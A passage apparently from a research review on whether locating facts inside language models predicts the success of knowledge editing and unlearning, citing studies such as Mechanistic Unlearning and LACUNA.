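A successful edit is poor evidence of where truthfulness was in the first place, because a trained edit can introduce behaviour that the head never produced before. Successful edits to random heads therefore don't show that those heads normally contribute to truthfulness. The same caution applies to the heads selected in *StyliTruth*.

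Later work has found that the location itself can be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The relationship between location and editing also differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one, the correlation across layers between the tracing effect and the success of edits was 0.98. In the other, it was 0.33, and edits also worked well in layers where tracing found little. Two other methods of locating facts closely agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch was not specific to one method.

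Locating components can still help if researchers ask what each one does, as well as how much it affects the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished the layers that look up a fact from later components that extract it and put it into the answer. For facts about athletes, they identified the lookup layers by finding where probes quickly got better at reading an athlete's sport. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods were often no better than edits to the whole model. Edits confined to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers asked the question in another format, or retrained the model on half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back. Tracing may favour the extraction components, and changing those can leave the fact in place, where the model can still retrieve it by another route.

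The clearest test uses facts that researchers placed in known weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing knowledge stopped the models from giving the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. A simple method that targeted the right weights removed the details much more thoroughly.

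This suggests that location matters for erasing a fact even if it matters little for overriding one. An editor can make a model say "Rome" by outweighing the stored "Paris" at some point before the output, but removing "Paris" requires reaching every place that holds it. However, Boglioni and colleagues confined each fact to a known set of weights, which ordinary training does not do.

The side effects of a repair depend on more than location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and removal methods the same and varied only the model. With all three methods, models with less entangled internal representations lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Choosing a repair in advance remains difficult. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared editing a specific part of a model with training it to imitate human corrections, and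 none of the quick measurements it tested could predict which would work better on a given model.
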